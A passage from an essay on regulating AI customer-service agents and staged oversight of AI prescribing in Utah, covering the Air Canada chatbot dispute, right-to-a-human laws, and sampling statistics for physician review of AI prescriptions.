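Moffatt reached people at Air Canada. One gave the approximate bereavement fare by phone before the first flight. Another admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline says it offered a $200 coupon, but the dispute remained unresolved. A legal right to reach a person would not have helped, because Moffatt needed someone willing and able to refund the money.

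This is a serious objection to relying on such a right. The person may also be slow to answer or bad at the job. The preamble to the Spanish law describes customers who call repeatedly and get conflicting information from staff, some of whom have no specific training. Automation could make this worse if those staff lose practice with ordinary cases.

Baker Johnson of UJET, a contact-centre software company, makes a related point about the American bill in Smart Customer Service's *Bill Seeks to Protect Americans' Access to U.S.-Based Customer Service*. Johnson argues that the fundamental problem is outdated systems that don't share information, whether the agent is a person or an AI. UJET would benefit if companies replaced those systems, but Johnson is right that a worker who can't see the order record may be no more useful than the AI agent.

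Supporters of the right to reach a person can reply that it gives companies a reason to improve their AI, since each hand-over costs money, but that cost also gives companies a reason to make customers wait. Suppose a company has a million contacts a year, 10% of customers ask for a person, and each hand-over costs $6. The company spends $600,000 a year on hand-overs. Improving the AI agent enough to cut requests to 6% would save $240,000. Letting the queue grow until half of the customers who ask for a person hang up would save $300,000, with no improvement to the AI agent.

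The incentive therefore works properly only if the company can't save money by making human workers hard to reach or unable to help. Spain's waiting limit makes it much harder for a company to deter customers with long queues, at least on the stricter reading. The EU directive has no such limit. The American bill requires an immediate transfer but doesn't define "immediately". Even a customer who reaches a worker at once may find that the worker can only repeat the policy.

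Regulators can limit waiting times more easily than they can ensure that workers have the authority to help. An inspector can time a queue, but requiring everyone who answers to be able to grant any refund would be expensive and would invite abuse. Spain's route to a supervisor is a reasonable compromise if the supervisor can do more than the first worker. Even without a supervisor, I think the right to reach a person has some value, because a person can sometimes understand a problem that the AI agent has misread. The right helps much less when the problem is already understood but nobody has the authority to settle it.

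### Permission in stages

Utah lets companies try AI in work that the law normally reserves for licensed people. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to change how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can't do so without the agency that regulates the industry.

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments. The pilot lasts one year, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions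 without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

This goes further than replacing scripted work, because the AI makes a decision that a professional would otherwise make. A call centre could still use the same stages, with a worker approving an AI agent's first refunds and later checking only a sample.

The more common a harm is, the more likely it is to appear in the first 100 or 500 cases. The table shows the chance that it occurs at least once, assuming cases are independent.

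| True rate of the harm | In the first 100 patients | In the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The first 100 patients are therefore enough to reveal a common fault, such as often recommending too strong a cream. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear among them, and more likely than not wouldn't appear among 500 either. If a harm doesn't occur in 500 cases, the rule of three supports only the conclusion that its rate is probably below about 0.6%, or 1 in 167.

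Those figures also assume that the physician recognises every harm. A reviewer who sees only what the patient told the AI will miss whatever the patient left out, such as a pregnancy or an allergy. The doctor who rang back about William Mead had a similar problem because the doctor did not have William's records. Some reactions appear only after treatment begins, so somebody has to follow up with patients.

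The short list of treatments probably protects more against rare harms than the number of reviews does, because it limits the harm a wrong decision can do. A refund limit does the same for an AI agent in a shop. For the same reason, 100 cases may be a sensible first stage for acne creams but far too few for heart drugs.

Utah used larger numbers in an earlier pilot, which began in January 2026 and lets Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions. It covers about 190 drugs, including some for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI can act alone, and that reviewers then sample about 10%. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the stages as reviews of 250 patients in real time and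 another 1,000 afterwards. Counting by class is safer than counting across all patients, because 250 correct renewals of blood pressure pills are weak evidence that the AI can renew antidepressants correctly.

In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is "a controlled test" of safety and governance. Hooper Lundy also notes that the incidents reported so far posed, at most, a minor-to-moderate risk to patients. The pilot was still running seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

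The incident figures are encouraging, but they come from comparing the AI's decisions with those of supervising clinicians, so they lack a human baseline. That baseline would have to include doctors' own mistakes and the patients who would not have received their medicine without the AI.

Before the pilot starts, somebody also has to decide how many disagreements or harms would keep it at its current stage and what would send it back to an earlier one, because reaching 100 or 500 patients is not in itself a performance threshold. The final stage also needs a rule about volume. If reviewers check 20 prescriptions a week, they see 20% of them when the AI writes 100, but only 1% when it writes 2,000.
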